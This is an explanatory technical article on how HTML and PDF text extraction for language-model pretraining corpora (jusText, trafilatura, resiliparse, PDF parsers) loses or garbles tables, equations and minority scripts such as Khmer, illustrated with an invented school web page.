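# How text extraction loses tables, equations and minority scripts from pretraining data

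## How web pages and PDFs become training text

Text extraction turns web pages and PDFs into the plain text on which language models train. A model does most of its learning by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in its pretraining data, which now runs to trillions of tokens. Most open collections of this data start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered since 2007. Web pages are stored there as HTML, the markup from which a browser draws a page, while PDFs are files laid out for print. Extraction software has to find the words in both and write them out as one string of characters. This often loses or garbles tables, equations and sentences in scripts (writing systems) that are rare on the web, though ordinary paragraphs come through fairly well.

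This section uses an invented example, an English web page about boiling points published by a school in Phnom Penh. It has a 120-word paragraph and a table with two column headings and four rows (water 100, ethanol 78, acetone 56, mercury 357). Below the table are the formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, with five-ninths written as a stacked fraction, and one sentence in Khmer. Khmer is Cambodia's main language and is written in its own script, without spaces between words. A menu, a cookie notice and a footer surround the content.

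### Fetching and storage

Common Crawl's crawler downloads the page and writes the server's full response, including the HTML, to a WARC file. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes two other formats: WAT files, which hold links and other metadata, and WET files, which hold the page's body text without markup or images. If the teacher pasted the formula in as a picture, the HTML contains only the picture's address, and no later stage that works on text can recover the formula. The crawler also cuts off large files, keeping at most 1 MiB of each until March 2025 and at most 5 MiB since then. The school page is far below either limit, but a scanned textbook chapter in PDF may exceed them.

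A file stores letters as numbers, and software has to guess which numbering the page uses. A wrong guess turns the Khmer sentence into accented Latin letters and stray symbols. Sebastian, answering for the project on its user group in *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, acknowledged that the WET conversion has trouble with this step.

### Extraction

Most of a WARC file is of no use to a language model. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) gives navigation bars, hidden elements and visual styling as examples. Corpus builders call menus, notices and footers "boilerplate" and the rest of the page "main content". Boilerplate makes up much of the text even after all the markup is removed. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), taking every word in the HTML gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while trafilatura, an extractor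 that tries to keep only main content, gave about 45 billion. These totals don't show how much of the missing 55 billion was menus and how much was tables.

Dataset builders accept this loss of text because the resulting models perform better. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind the DCLM corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared WET text with the output of two extractors, trafilatura and resiliparse. Models trained on either extractor's output averaged at least 2.5 points higher across 22 tasks than models trained on WET text.

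What happens to the boiling-point table depends on the extractor. In the samples that Li and colleagues (2026) inspected, jusText, the oldest of the three common extractors, generally removed tables. Trafilatura rebuilt them in a plain-text table format but sometimes lost the cells' contents. Resiliparse put spaces between cells but sometimes ran columns together, so a row could come out as "ethanol78".

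Extraction can also damage the formula. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, report that formulas drawn in the browser by the MathJax library often come out as raw LaTeX typesetting code or not at all. With other kinds of markup, the stacked fraction 5/9 can become 59. The extracted text then reads C = 59(F − 32), which puts the boiling point of water at 10,620 °C.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) limits its web text to English partly because jusText cannot handle languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which do not separate words with spaces. Khmer is also written without spaces between words.

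Dataset builders run fixed rules over every page because better tools cost too much to use at that scale. Ma and colleagues count 300 billion HTML documents in Common Crawl. They trained a small language model to pick out main content, but running it on every document was too expensive. Instead, they grouped pages that share a template, ran the model on one page from each of 1.2 billion groups (0.4% of all pages), and turned its choices into rules for the rest.

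Even among rule-based tools, speed can decide which one is used. Li and colleagues (2024) found that resiliparse and trafilatura led to similar models and chose resiliparse because it ran eight times faster. In *FLUX* (2026), processing the same 10,000 WARC files took 6.6 hours of computing with resiliparse and 47.3 with trafilatura.

Corpus builders tend to reuse extracted text rather than repeat the extraction. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) kept only the plain-text version of its crawl data because storage space was limited. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) used DCLM's extracted text for the crawls it needed wherever that text was available. Tables that resiliparse damaged when extracting one corpus therefore stay damaged in later corpora that reuse its text.

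### Language identification and quality filters

Language identification software guesses the language of each document, and dataset builders discard documents outside the languages they want. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a lightweight classifier that covers 176 languages, dropped any document whose top score fell below 0.65, and kept the English ones. After this step, 48% of the original documents remained. The school page is classified as English, so its Khmer sentence is kept. If the teacher had written the page in Khmer, the filter would have discarded all of it, including the table and the formula, which don't depend on the language.

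A multilingual corpus can recover pages that an English filter removed, but only as the extractor left them. *FineWeb2* (2025) starts from the roughly 60% of documents that the English filter of an earlier corpus, FineWeb, had excluded, and trafilatura had already processed all of them. The extractor jusText does part of the language filtering itself. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that jusText's search for common words removes pages that lack recognisable language cues.

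Quality filters, which are meant to catch spam and debris, run next. Suppose the extractor printed the boiling-point table as ten lines, with one cell per line. Penedo and colleagues (2023) delete any line that consists only of digits or of a single word, which removes nine of the ten lines and leaves only "Boiling point (°C)". Another rule discards the whole document if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of its words. Here they contain nine of about 140 words, or over 6%, so the table causes the filter to discard the paragraph, the formula and the Khmer sentence as well.

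The formula can also cause the whole page to be dropped. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter, taken from the older C4 corpus, that drops every document containing a curly bracket. LaTeX writes five-ninths as `\frac{5}{9}`, so the filter would remove the page if extraction kept the formula intact, but not if extraction garbled it into "59". The filter removed 2.8% of tokens in the paper's test, which doesn't break that figure down by kind of page. Another filter drops documents in which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. With one table cell per line, 11 of the school page's 13 lines are that short, so this filter would drop the page.

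The order of the filters affects the reason recorded for removing a document. *Olmo 3* reports removals stage by stage, starting from 252.6 billion documents. Length rules removed 103.4 billion, symbol rules 56.5 billion, and the English filter, which ran late, only 6.2 billion. About 60% of FineWeb's documents failed its English test, so most pages in other languages had probably been removed from the Olmo pool as too short or too full of symbols before their language was checked. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different extractors.

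### Deduplication

The last stage removes repeated text, much of it harmlessly. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a German corpus, deduplication removed 86% of the extracted documents, largely because the corpus pools many crawls that contain the same texts. Finer-grained methods do more damage to tables. Penedo and colleagues (2023) cut every copy of any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one place. A long boiling-point table that many sites had copied from one reference work would disappear from all of them.

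Soldaini and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs, about 70% of all paragraphs in their crawl data. They defined a paragraph as the text between two line breaks, so a table cell on its own line counts as one. Cells such as "Water" and "100" appear on many pages and can be removed as repeats, while the school's own paragraph stays unless somebody copied it.

### PDFs

PDFs go through similar stages, but a parser, a program that turns a PDF into structured text, replaces the HTML extractor. Its job is harder because a PDF mostly records where characters sit on the page. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute used its own crawler to collect 238 million PDFs from academic sites. Among files with machine-readable text, a language detector kept only those in English. A parser called olmOCR then converted the pages, and a simpler program handled those where olmOCR failed. The team excluded any document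 that needed the simpler program for more than one page in 250, which left 160 million documents.

Deduplication and a screen for personal information cut the number to 148 million, and a last set of rules cut it to 108 million. Two of those rules excluded documents made up of more than 30% tables and documents with more than 20% numbers. If the school issued its boiling points as a printable data sheet, these rules would exclude the sheet no matter how well the parser had read it.

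### Which corpora used which extractor

Until about 2020 most builders used the WET files because, according to Gao and colleagues, these files took fewer resources to download and process. Builders of the newer corpora start from the WARC files and run their own extractors.

| Corpus | Source of the text | What decided the choice | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | WET files | Less to download and process | Gao and colleagues |
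| The Pile (2021) | jusText | Visual inspection of the output | Gao and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | trafilatura | Best in an earlier test on blogs and news | Penedo and colleagues (2023) |
| Dolma (2024) | WET files | Part of an existing pipeline, CCNet | Soldaini and colleagues |
| DCLM (2024) | resiliparse | Speed | Li and colleagues (2024) |
| FineWeb (2024) | trafilatura | Less menu text, better models than with WET | Penedo and colleagues (2024) |
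| Nemotron-CC (2024) | jusText | More tokens than trafilatura | Su and colleagues, below |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | resiliparse | Followed DCLM | *Olmo 3* |

Dolma's processing of Common Crawl pages starts from WET files, which Common Crawl itself produces from HTML, according to the datasheet that Soldaini and colleagues attached to the corpus. Li and colleagues (2026) report this correctly, but Ma and colleagues list Dolma, along with DCLM, as a user of resiliparse. Ma and colleagues probably confused it with its successor, Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, which did use resiliparse. According to the main text of *Olmo 3*, resiliparse ran on WARC files, but an appendix gives WET files. The main text must be correct, because WET files contain no HTML for an extractor to work on.

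The reasons in the third column are weaker than they look. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found jusText and trafilatura equally good by eye and preferred jusText because it left them 1,380 billion tokens after filtering, against 994 billion for trafilatura. Li and colleagues (2026) ran the output of both through DCLM's filters and got slightly fewer tokens from jusText than from trafilatura. Token yield seems to depend on the combination of extractor and filter, and neither count measures whether tables survived extraction.

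### Missing, garbled or mislabelled

Content can fail to reach a model properly in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. It can be missing, like a table that jusText removed. It can be garbled, like C = 59(F − 32). Or it can be intact but filed under the wrong language or script, like the Khmer sentence in a corpus labelled English.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, has examples of both garbled text and documents in the wrong language. A repair program changed at least one character in 56% of the documents from one of its source collections. That figure overstates the garbling because the program also replaces curly apostrophes and expands ellipses, according to Gao and colleagues. Language identification then checked 1.08 million documents gathered as Somali and found that 1,743 of them, about 0.16%, were in English.

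Extracted text doesn't mark where content was lost. If the school's paragraph ends with "as the table below shows" and the extractor has dropped the table, the text runs straight on to the next sentence and still reads as clean prose. Inspection is unlikely to catch the loss, because people who look over extracted text look for leftover junk. Penedo and colleagues (2024) preferred trafilatura because they saw less boilerplate and menu text in its output. Gao and colleagues noticed that jusText discarded more than many other extractors, but they didn't consider this a major drawback because there was so much crawl data.

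*RefinedGAW* lost 1.09 billion page captures at extraction, 58% of the total, but this count combines pages on which trafilatura failed with pages that yielded 300 characters or fewer. A page whose only substance was a table could be in either group, so the count doesn't help much in measuring how many tables were lost. In the datasheet for Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues answered a standard question about known errors in the data with "Not that we are aware of", and mentioned only that network faults might have lost a negligible portion of the crawl.

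## Why HTML extractors discard tables, equations and unfamiliar scripts

The extractors behind most open corpora are free software, so anyone can apply their rules to a page by hand and see what the extractor would keep. This proves which losses must happen to a page of a given form, but not how often they happen, which depends on how many such pages are on the web.

The school page about boiling points serves again here, with one addition. Suppose the teacher also posted a short Python program just above the footer, which converts the four boiling points from Fahrenheit:

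```python
def to_celsius(f):
    return (f - 32) * 5 / 9
for f in (212, 173, 133, 675):
    print(f, to_celsius(f))
```

### How jusText labels blocks

Jan Pomikálek developed jusText during doctoral research at Masaryk University in Brno, and its first public release was in 2011. The current version is 3.0.2, from February 2025, according to its page in the Python package index (PyPI's *jusText*). The default settings below come from the source code of a Rust port that copies the values of version 3.0.2 (docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*).

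The program first deletes scripts, style sheets, the page's head section, form controls and embedded objects. It then splits the page into blocks wherever a tag begins something that browsers show separately, such as a paragraph, heading, list item or preformatted text. These tags include tables, rows and cells, so every table cell becomes its own block, and no later step rejoins the cells in a row.

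For each block jusText measures the length in characters, the share of characters that sit inside links, and the share of words that are stopwords. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "is", and the user supplies a list of them for the page's language. Sentences can hardly do without these words, while menus and lists contain few. The program then applies these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

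1. If links hold more than 20% of the characters, or the text contains a copyright sign, the block is bad.
2. If the block is shorter than 70 characters, it is bad if it contains any link and "short" if it contains none.
3. If at least 32% of the words are stopwords, the block is good when it is longer than 200 characters and "near-good" otherwise.
4. If at least 30% of the words are stopwords, the block is near-good.
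5. Any other block is bad.

jusText classifies a short block as "bad" if it contains even one link. One of the project's own tests, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the justext.core.classify_paragraphs function in jusText*, uses two blocks containing the same 38 characters. jusText labels the block without a link "short" and the one with a link "bad".

The stopword thresholds also leave little margin for ordinary English. Typical English is 30 to 40% stopwords, according to *Stop Words in Text Processing*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's data-preparation toolkit, NeMo Curator. The share depends on the stopword list, but a terse paragraph of real English can evidently fall below 30% and be classified as bad.

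A second pass classifies the short and near-good blocks based on the blocks around them. A bug report on Polar, a site for funding open-source work, quotes the Python code. For each short block, the program searches in both directions for the nearest block labelled good or bad, counting the edge of the page as bad. If both have the same label, the short block takes it. If they differ, the short block becomes good only when a near-good block lies between it and the bad one.

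Near-good blocks become bad only if the nearest labelled blocks on both sides are bad. jusText also normally keeps a short heading when a good block follows within 200 characters. The output contains only the blocks that end up good.

### What jusText keeps of the school page

The example below applies the default settings and the English stopword list to the school page. I assume that 45 of the paragraph's 120 words are stopwords, the Khmer sentence is 90 characters long, and the menu, cookie notice and footer are mostly links.

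| Block | Characters | Stopwords | First label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, cookie notice, footer | any | not tested | bad | dropped |
| English paragraph | about 700 | 45 of 120 (38%) | good | kept |
| Each of the ten table cells | 2 to 18 | not tested | short | dropped |
| Formula, `$C = \frac{5}{9}(F - 32)$` | 25 | not tested | short | dropped |
| Khmer sentence | 90 | 0 of 1 | bad | dropped |
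| Python program | 97 | 2 of 19 (11%) | bad | dropped |

jusText keeps only the English paragraph. It discards the program because "for" and "in" are the only ordinary function words there, and counting "return" as well would still leave the program far below 30%. It discards the Khmer sentence because it finds words by splitting at spaces, so a sentence without spaces counts as one very long word that is not on the English list.

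The extractor discards the table cells and the formula for a different reason. They are all short blocks, with the good English paragraph above them, the bad Khmer sentence below, and no near-good block in between. If the teacher had followed the formula with an ordinary English sentence of at least 70 characters, that sentence would have been near-good, and the extractor would have kept all ten cells and the formula. But it would have put each cell on its own line, and the line filters used for RefinedWeb delete text laid out that way.

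jusText has no specific rule against tables, but *JusText*, the program's page at Masaryk University's Natural Language Processing Centre, lists them with navigation and advertisements among the things it removes. Much of this removal is due to links. Suppose that each liquid's name in the table links to a page about that liquid. jusText then immediately classifies "Water", "Ethanol", "Acetone" and "Mercury" as bad, so each number except the last is between two bad blocks. The last number and the two column headings have a bad block on one side and no near-good block that would cause jusText to keep them. jusText therefore removes the whole table, even if there are good English paragraphs directly above and below it. Many reference tables have such links in their first column, which is consistent with the finding of Li and colleagues (2026) that jusText generally removed tables from the pages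 they sampled.

Formulas inside a paragraph can cause jusText to delete the prose around them. A 40-word paragraph with 15 stopwords has a stopword share of 37.5%. The conversion formula, typed with the spaces shown in the table above, adds five "words" that are not on any stopword list. With one such formula the share falls to 33%, and the paragraph is still good. With two it falls to 30%, which makes the paragraph near-good and dependent on its neighbours. With three it falls to 27%, and jusText deletes the whole paragraph. If the writer had typed the formulas without spaces, each would have counted as one word, and the share with three would have been 35%. jusText also classes a long derivation on its own lines as bad, whatever surrounds it, if it has more than 70 characters and no stopwords.

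### Languages without a stopword list

The Rust port of jusText includes 100 stopword lists, according to docs.rs' *justext 0.1.0*. There are lists for Volapük and Ido, two invented languages, but none for Thai, Burmese or Amharic, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Khmer, Lao, Tibetan, Chinese and Japanese are also missing, as are Somali and Hausa, which use the Latin alphabet. jusText can count Amharic words because they are separated by spaces, but an Amharic paragraph has no matches on the English list, so jusText classifies it as bad at any length. A page entirely in Amharic yields no text unless the user supplies a stopword list or changes the settings.

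A stopword list alone would not be enough for Khmer or Thai. In 2011, version 1.2.0 of the program switched the length tests from words to characters so that it would work for Japanese, Chinese and Thai without a list, according to PyPI. The stopword share still depends on spaces. The calculation shown on docs.rs splits the text at white space and looks up each piece in the list, so a Thai sentence without spaces is looked up as one piece and doesn't match any of the words.

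Running jusText with an empty stopword list and both stopword thresholds at zero avoids this problem. Any block of 70 characters or more with few links is then good or near-good. On the school page, the Khmer sentence and the Python program become near-good. The table cells and the formula are kept too, because the nearest labelled block below the table is now one that jusText keeps. Only the menu, the cookie notice and the footer are removed. However, jusText can no longer recognise most long boilerplate without links, such as a legal disclaimer, so these settings work well only where a page's clutter consists mostly of links.

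NVIDIA's NeMo Curator adds its own stopword lists for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. For these languages and Korean, it computes the stopword share but skips the final step that removes boilerplate blocks. NVIDIA says the aim is to avoid "over-removal in non-spaced scripts". The list of exceptions is slightly off, since it includes Korean, which puts spaces between words, and omits Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tibetan, which do not.

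### Trafilatura

Trafilatura's main rules don't use stopwords, so they don't put the table or the Khmer sentence at a disadvantage. But Trafilatura also runs other extractors and sometimes uses their output instead, which puts both at risk. This description is based on the current online documentation and source code. RefinedWeb and FineWeb used earlier releases, whose thresholds may have been different.

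Trafilatura's core code strips out unwanted elements, sets readers' comments apart and runs its own extractor on the rest. It then compares the result with other extractors' output unless the user has chosen fast mode. It first compares its text with that of Readability, a generic program for finding the main article on a page. Readability's text replaces Trafilatura's if Trafilatura found nothing, or if Readability's text is more than twice as long and isn't raw data.

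Trafilatura has a special rule for pages full of tables. If its result has no paragraph text, or more tables than paragraphs, it treats the result as "structurally deficient" and uses readability's version instead, provided that version is reasonably long and at least half the length of its own. The school page has one table and three paragraphs (the prose, the formula and the Khmer sentence), so the rule doesn't affect it, but it would affect a page with one introductory paragraph and two data tables.

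Trafilatura next tries jusText if the text chosen so far is very short or still contains leftover elements such as a navigation bar, a footer or a figure. It uses looser settings than jusText's defaults, counting blocks as short below 50 characters and setting the stopword thresholds at 10% and 20%. If there are leftover elements, Trafilatura accepts jusText's version even when the text it replaces is up to three times as long. According to a comment in the code, the developers tried ratios between 2 and 4 before settling on 3. Because jusText returns plain paragraphs, any table cells that survive lose their rows and columns.

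These rules can combine to discard tables. A page with more tables than paragraphs goes to readability. If readability's copy contains a figure element, jusText runs next, and its output may omit the tables and still be selected with a third of the text. The code doesn't show how many pages meet these conditions.

The fallback also treats scripts unevenly, and a minority script is safer on a page of its own than beside English. When the user names no language, trafilatura merges all of jusText's stopword lists into one, which helps languages that share some short words with a listed language but doesn't help Khmer. On a page written wholly in Khmer, jusText returns nothing, so trafilatura keeps the text it already had. On the mixed school page, jusText would return only the English paragraph, and if trafilatura accepted that version, the Khmer sentence would be lost.

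If the text is still too short, trafilatura runs a last extractor, called the baseline, on the original page. Trafilatura's *Python usage* describes it as targeting only text paragraphs and JSON metadata. A page whose only real content is one small table is likely to reach this step, and trafilatura returns nothing for pages whose final text is below a minimum length. Such pages may account for some of the extraction failures that RefinedGAW counted.

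Several options affect tables and formulas. By default, the extractor keeps tables and readers' comments but drops images, links and formatting such as bold type. A corpus builder who follows the guide's advice for faster processing may lose tables unintentionally, because the recommended settings turn off comments, tables and the fallback extractors together. The guide and the code also disagree in places. The guide presents the fallbacks as a remedy for short results, but in normal mode the code runs readability on nearly every page. The guide also says that the high-precision setting skips the fallback stages, but the code skips only the baseline. The code of the release used to build an old corpus is therefore a better source than the guide for reconstructing how its text was extracted.

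### Resiliparse

The *HTML2Text* chapter of Resiliparse's current manual describes a converter that prints all visible text in the page's body, skips scripts and style sheets, and adds simple formatting such as list bullets. DCLM's builders ran it with the main-content option on, which adds rules that remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and hidden elements. Resiliparse applies these rules to tags and patterns in the HTML without measuring wording or length, so they are the same for Khmer and English. All the content of the school page should come through, including the Python program with its line breaks, which the converter preserves in preformatted text.

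The main-content rules can misclassify a whole region of a page. If the school's site placed its table inside a sidebar element, the rules would presumably remove the table along with the sidebar, whatever the cells contained. A table that is kept can still come out damaged, as the merged columns in the first section show. The manual explains how the converter treats paragraphs, lists and preformatted text, but not table cells.

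Later software can also remove text that resiliparse keeps. According to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, NeMo Curator runs resiliparse with the main-content option on, but by default it then keeps only paragraphs in which at least 32% of the words are stopwords. This removes a row printed as "Water 100", which has no stopwords, along with the formula and the program. The filter is jusText's strictest test without the second pass that sometimes keeps a short block between two good ones. A corpus described as extracted with resiliparse may have gone through this filter.

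### How web pages store equations

Equations pose a problem that tables don't, because web pages store them in many different ways and the readable formula often isn't in the text. To build *OpenWebMath*, a corpus of mathematical web pages, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) searched small portions of Common Crawl for pages containing the LaTeX command `\frac` and extended their code until it covered the ways of writing formulas that they found, seven in total. Some pages put LaTeX environments such as `equation` and `align` directly in their text, and some rely on MathJax. Others use MathML, the markup language for mathematics, with or without a LaTeX copy attached. The rest keep the LaTeX in a tag attribute, an image's web address, or the output of a WordPress plugin.

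A general-purpose extractor prints the text between tags and ignores most of what is inside the tags themselves, which produces the following results for the temperature formula.

| How the page stores the formula | What the extractor prints |
|---|---|
| LaTeX between delimiters, for the browser to draw | The LaTeX source with its delimiters, if the block survives |
| LaTeX inside a script element | Nothing |
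| MathML alone | `C=59(F−32)`, perhaps with stray spaces |
| MathML with a LaTeX copy | `C=59(F−32)`, then the LaTeX source |
| LaTeX in an attribute of a tag | Nothing from the attribute |
| Image with LaTeX in its address | Nothing |
| Image with LaTeX as its alternative text | Nothing, or the LaTeX if the extractor prints alternative text |

Text extraction loses fractions in MathML because the numerator and denominator are separate elements and the fraction bar is part of the layout, not a character. Superscripts in ordinary HTML are lost in the same way, so x² becomes x2.

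KaTeX, another widely used library, behaves like MathJax when it runs in the browser. When the site runs it in advance, the stored page contains each equation as MathML, as LaTeX and in a version for display, and a simple extractor may print all three in a row. The display version has an attribute that tells screen readers to skip it. Resiliparse's main-content rules probably remove this version, since they remove a link with the same attribute in the manual's example.

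WordPress often puts a formula's LaTeX in an image's alternative text, the description a browser shows when the image fails to load, so an extractor that keeps this text can recover the formula. Resiliparse has an option to print alternative text, which is on by default according to its manual chapter but off according to the reference page for the same function. NeMo Curator explicitly turns the option off. Trafilatura keeps alternative text only with its image option, which is off by default and labeled experimental in the notes in its core code.

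Paster and colleagues found that most LaTeX on the web uses MathJax. They had started from the method behind Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google built in 2022. That method extracted formulas from script elements and from the LaTeX copies attached to MathML, but Paster and colleagues found extremely few of these elements in Common Crawl. MathJax creates the script elements when a browser loads the page, and Common Crawl stores the page as the server sent it, before any script has run. They suspected that Google's own copies of web pages were different.

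Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, which is partly lucky for equations written in LaTeX. If it did, the LaTeX would move into elements that jusText and resiliparse delete. Instead, it stays in the page's visible text, and a general-purpose extractor can pass it on intact. It can still be lost to jusText's stopword test or, later, to filters such as the one that drops every document with a curly bracket.

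An extractor can keep the LaTeX source without recognising it as mathematics. Page authors choose their own delimiters, and one page that the paper reproduces opens its formulas with `[tex]`. The usual delimiter, the dollar sign, also appears in prices, so a program that treated everything between two dollar signs as LaTeX would read the "5 or" in "$5 or $10" as a formula.

### How OpenWebMath repaired the extraction

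Paster and colleagues judged that existing extractors did reasonably well on average but poorly on many sites where mathematics is common. They built their own on top of resiliparse, which they found much faster than jusText. Their program treats a page as a MathJax page if it contains the word "MathJax" or, failing that, common LaTeX symbols. It then searches the page's code for the author's settings, adds any custom delimiters to a long default list, and treats any text between a pair of delimiters as an equation. It puts a backslash before dollar signs that aren't part of an equation, so that a model can tell prices from formulas. Where a page has only MathML, a style sheet translates it into LaTeX, which preserves fractions such as 5/9 that plain text extraction turns into 59.

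The other repairs concern the page around the formulas. Before resiliparse runs, the program removes hidden elements, buttons and clusters of links, and it marks code, tables and headings. It also works around resiliparse's main-content rules, which Paster and colleagues call "overly sensitive when removing boilerplate". After extraction it deletes lines containing stock menu phrases. It outputs either plain text or Markdown, a light markup for headings and tables, choosing at random so that the corpus contains both.

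This much care was possible because mathematics on the web is concentrated. Stack Exchange alone supplied 18% of the documents, and the top 100 of the corpus's 131,206 domains held 46% of the characters, so a rule written for one site could fix a large share of the corpus. The team also inspected the largest sites by hand. None of the extractors covered here is a comparable tool for tables or minority scripts, and anyone building one would first have to find out whether that content is similarly concentrated.

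Extraction also affected which pages the corpus kept. A classifier estimated from the surrounding words how likely each page was to be mathematical. Pages in which the extractor had found LaTeX needed a score above 0.17 to stay, and other pages needed a score above 0.8. Paster and colleagues set the lower threshold because they preferred keeping a few irrelevant pages to losing relevant ones. If a page's formulas were in a form that the extractor missed, the page lost them, and its remaining text had to meet the higher threshold.

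## Why PDFs yield broken equations, tables and scripts

HTML has tags that mark where a paragraph or table begins, but a PDF consists mostly of instructions for drawing a page. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes building a large corpus from web PDFs, summarizes these instructions as "put this glyph here, draw that line there, paint an image now", where a glyph is the shape of a character in a particular font. The file need not record which glyphs make up a sentence, table cell or fraction, so a parser has to infer this from their positions.

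The PDF Association, an industry body, objected in *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) that this account leaves out tagged PDFs, which also store information about structure and meaning. Tags can show which text belongs to which table cell, but they help only if the program that made the file wrote them correctly and the parser uses them.

### A fraction and a table

Suppose the school in Phnom Penh also publishes a PDF worksheet. It gives the density of a liquid as d = m₁/V, with the mass m₁ stacked above the volume V. A simplified version of the drawing instructions for this formula is:

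```
BT /F1 12 Tf 100 500 Td (d =) Tj ET
BT /F1 12 Tf 125 508 Td (m) Tj ET
BT /F1 8 Tf 134 505 Td (1) Tj ET
123 503 m 141 503 l S
BT /F1 12 Tf 128 491 Td (V) Tj ET
```

Each line that starts with `BT` sets a font size (12 or 8), moves to a position and draws the characters in brackets. The positions are distances from the left and bottom edges of the page, in units of 1/72 inch. The line without brackets draws the fraction bar.

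A basic parser reads only the text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file. If a PDF shows the equation `d = m₁/V` with `m₁` stacked above `V`, the parser collects the characters but skips the fraction bar. If it keeps the order of the file, it returns `d = m1 V`, which reads as mass times volume. If it sorts the text by height on the page, it may return `m1`, `d =` and `V` on three separate lines, because they sit at different heights. Either way, the subscript becomes an ordinary 1, since only its smaller size and lower position set it apart.

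The worksheet also has a table with three rows and three columns, in which the top heading spans the two columns on the right:

| | Boiling point (°C) | |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Sea level | 2,000 m |
| Water | 100 | 93 |

A parser that goes row by row returns:

```
Boiling point (°C)
Liquid Sea level 2,000 m
Water 100 93
```

All the words and numbers are there, but nothing shows that the top heading covers both columns of numbers, or that "Sea level" and "2,000 m" are separate headings. If the program that made the file drew the table column by column, a parser that keeps the file's order returns `Liquid Water Boiling point (°C) Sea level 100 2,000 m 93`. Empty cells cause a different error because the file has no text for them. If the teacher left out the sea-level figure, the last row would come out as `Water 93`, and 93 would appear to be the boiling point at sea level.

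Parsers often have to guess where spaces belong, because many programs that create PDFs separate words by moving to a new position without storing a space. Apache Tika (2018), an open-source text-extraction project, compared its parser with pdftotext on 528,618 PDFs from Common Crawl. Tika's parser more often joined numerals to neighbouring words, and in one German file it seems to have broken words into fragments such as "schaft" and "gung".

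### From glyphs to characters

The example above simplifies what is inside the brackets. A PDF stores character codes, which are numbers that select glyphs from a font. To produce text, a parser has to convert these codes to Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's scripts its own number. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe three ways of doing this, which parsers try in order:

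1. If the font comes with a ToUnicode map, a table that links codes to Unicode characters, the parser uses it.
2. Without a map, the parser looks up the names of the glyphs in the font's encoding and infers the characters from the names.
3. If the file has no encoding information either, the parser treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

Viewers don't need the ToUnicode map to draw the page, so a page can look correct even when its map is wrong or missing. Parsers also differ in how they carry out the fallback steps, so two parsers may return different text from the same file.

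Some maps are incomplete. One open-source parser, *unpdf 0.4.6* (docs.rs), skips any character code missing from the map and gives no warning. According to a comment in its source code, the missing codes are commonly spaces and control characters, but a missing letter would also be dropped.

*Making Sense of PDF Structures in the Wild at Scale* (Allison, 2021) describes a web PDF in which none of the characters had a Unicode mapping. Three parsers returned gibberish, with 99.9% of the words outside the vocabulary of the detected language. The language detector labelled two of the outputs as Romanized Urdu and the third as Romanized Bengali. With another file, two parsers returned normal German and a third returned 43,536 "words", only 10 of them common, so the choice of parser can determine whether the extracted text is readable.

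Garbled text can therefore end up in a corpus for a minority language. Apache Tika's language detector labelled one file as Bangla with over 99.99% confidence, although the file was mostly about 13,000 copies of the symbol that replaces undecodable characters. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language ID in the Wild* that most of the text labelled Varhadi, a language of central India, in one of Google's web crawls came from badly encoded PDFs. Newer language detectors may do better.

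### Vowel signs, right-to-left text and scans

In some scripts, a parser can get the text wrong even with a correct map from glyph codes to Unicode. The word ខ្មែរ ("Khmer") consists of five Unicode characters: a consonant, a sign that makes the next consonant a subscript, the second consonant, a vowel sign and a final consonant. On the page, the subscript consonant is a single glyph, so the map has to turn one code into two characters. The vowel sign is fourth in Unicode but appears at the far left of the word. A parser that reads the glyphs from left to right puts the vowel first, and the extracted word no longer matches the normal spelling in a search or in a model's vocabulary. Tamil and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, also have vowel signs that appear to the left of consonants they follow in Unicode.

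Urdu, Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but a PDF may store their glyphs in left-to-right order. In one Urdu file that a reviewer for Apache Tika examined, Tika's parser reversed the letters within words, returning ےہ for ہے ("is"). Among files that the language detector labelled as Urdu in both parsers' output, Tika's parser extracted 5,553 common Urdu words and pdftotext extracted 21,459, but the review did not establish how much of this gap came from reversed letters. Across all languages, the two parsers' totals differed by only 0.42%, so an overall score would have hidden the gap in Urdu. These figures are from 2018 and are weak evidence about current versions of either program.

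A scanned page is an image, so it has no characters to extract unless someone has already used optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text from it. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that a PDF may contain nothing but images. A text-layer parser returns an empty string for these files.

### Legacy fonts

Before most software supported Unicode, font designers put the letters of Tamil, Sinhala, Devanagari and other scripts in the positions meant for Latin letters. People could then type these scripts with ordinary keyboards and programs. In Baamini, a Tamil font, the code for "j" draws த and the code for "k" draws ம. The Tamil word for the Tamil language looks correct on the page, but a parser extracts Latin letters and a semicolon:

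| On the page | In the extracted text |
|---|---|
| தமிழ் | `jkpo;` |

This error is hard to detect automatically because the codes are valid codes for Latin characters, so the parser finds a match for all of them and reports no problem. Later filters may then discard the text or label it as the wrong language. Caswell and colleagues found that the text labelled Aymara, a language of the Andes, and the text labelled Turkmen were both mostly misrendered non-Unicode text.

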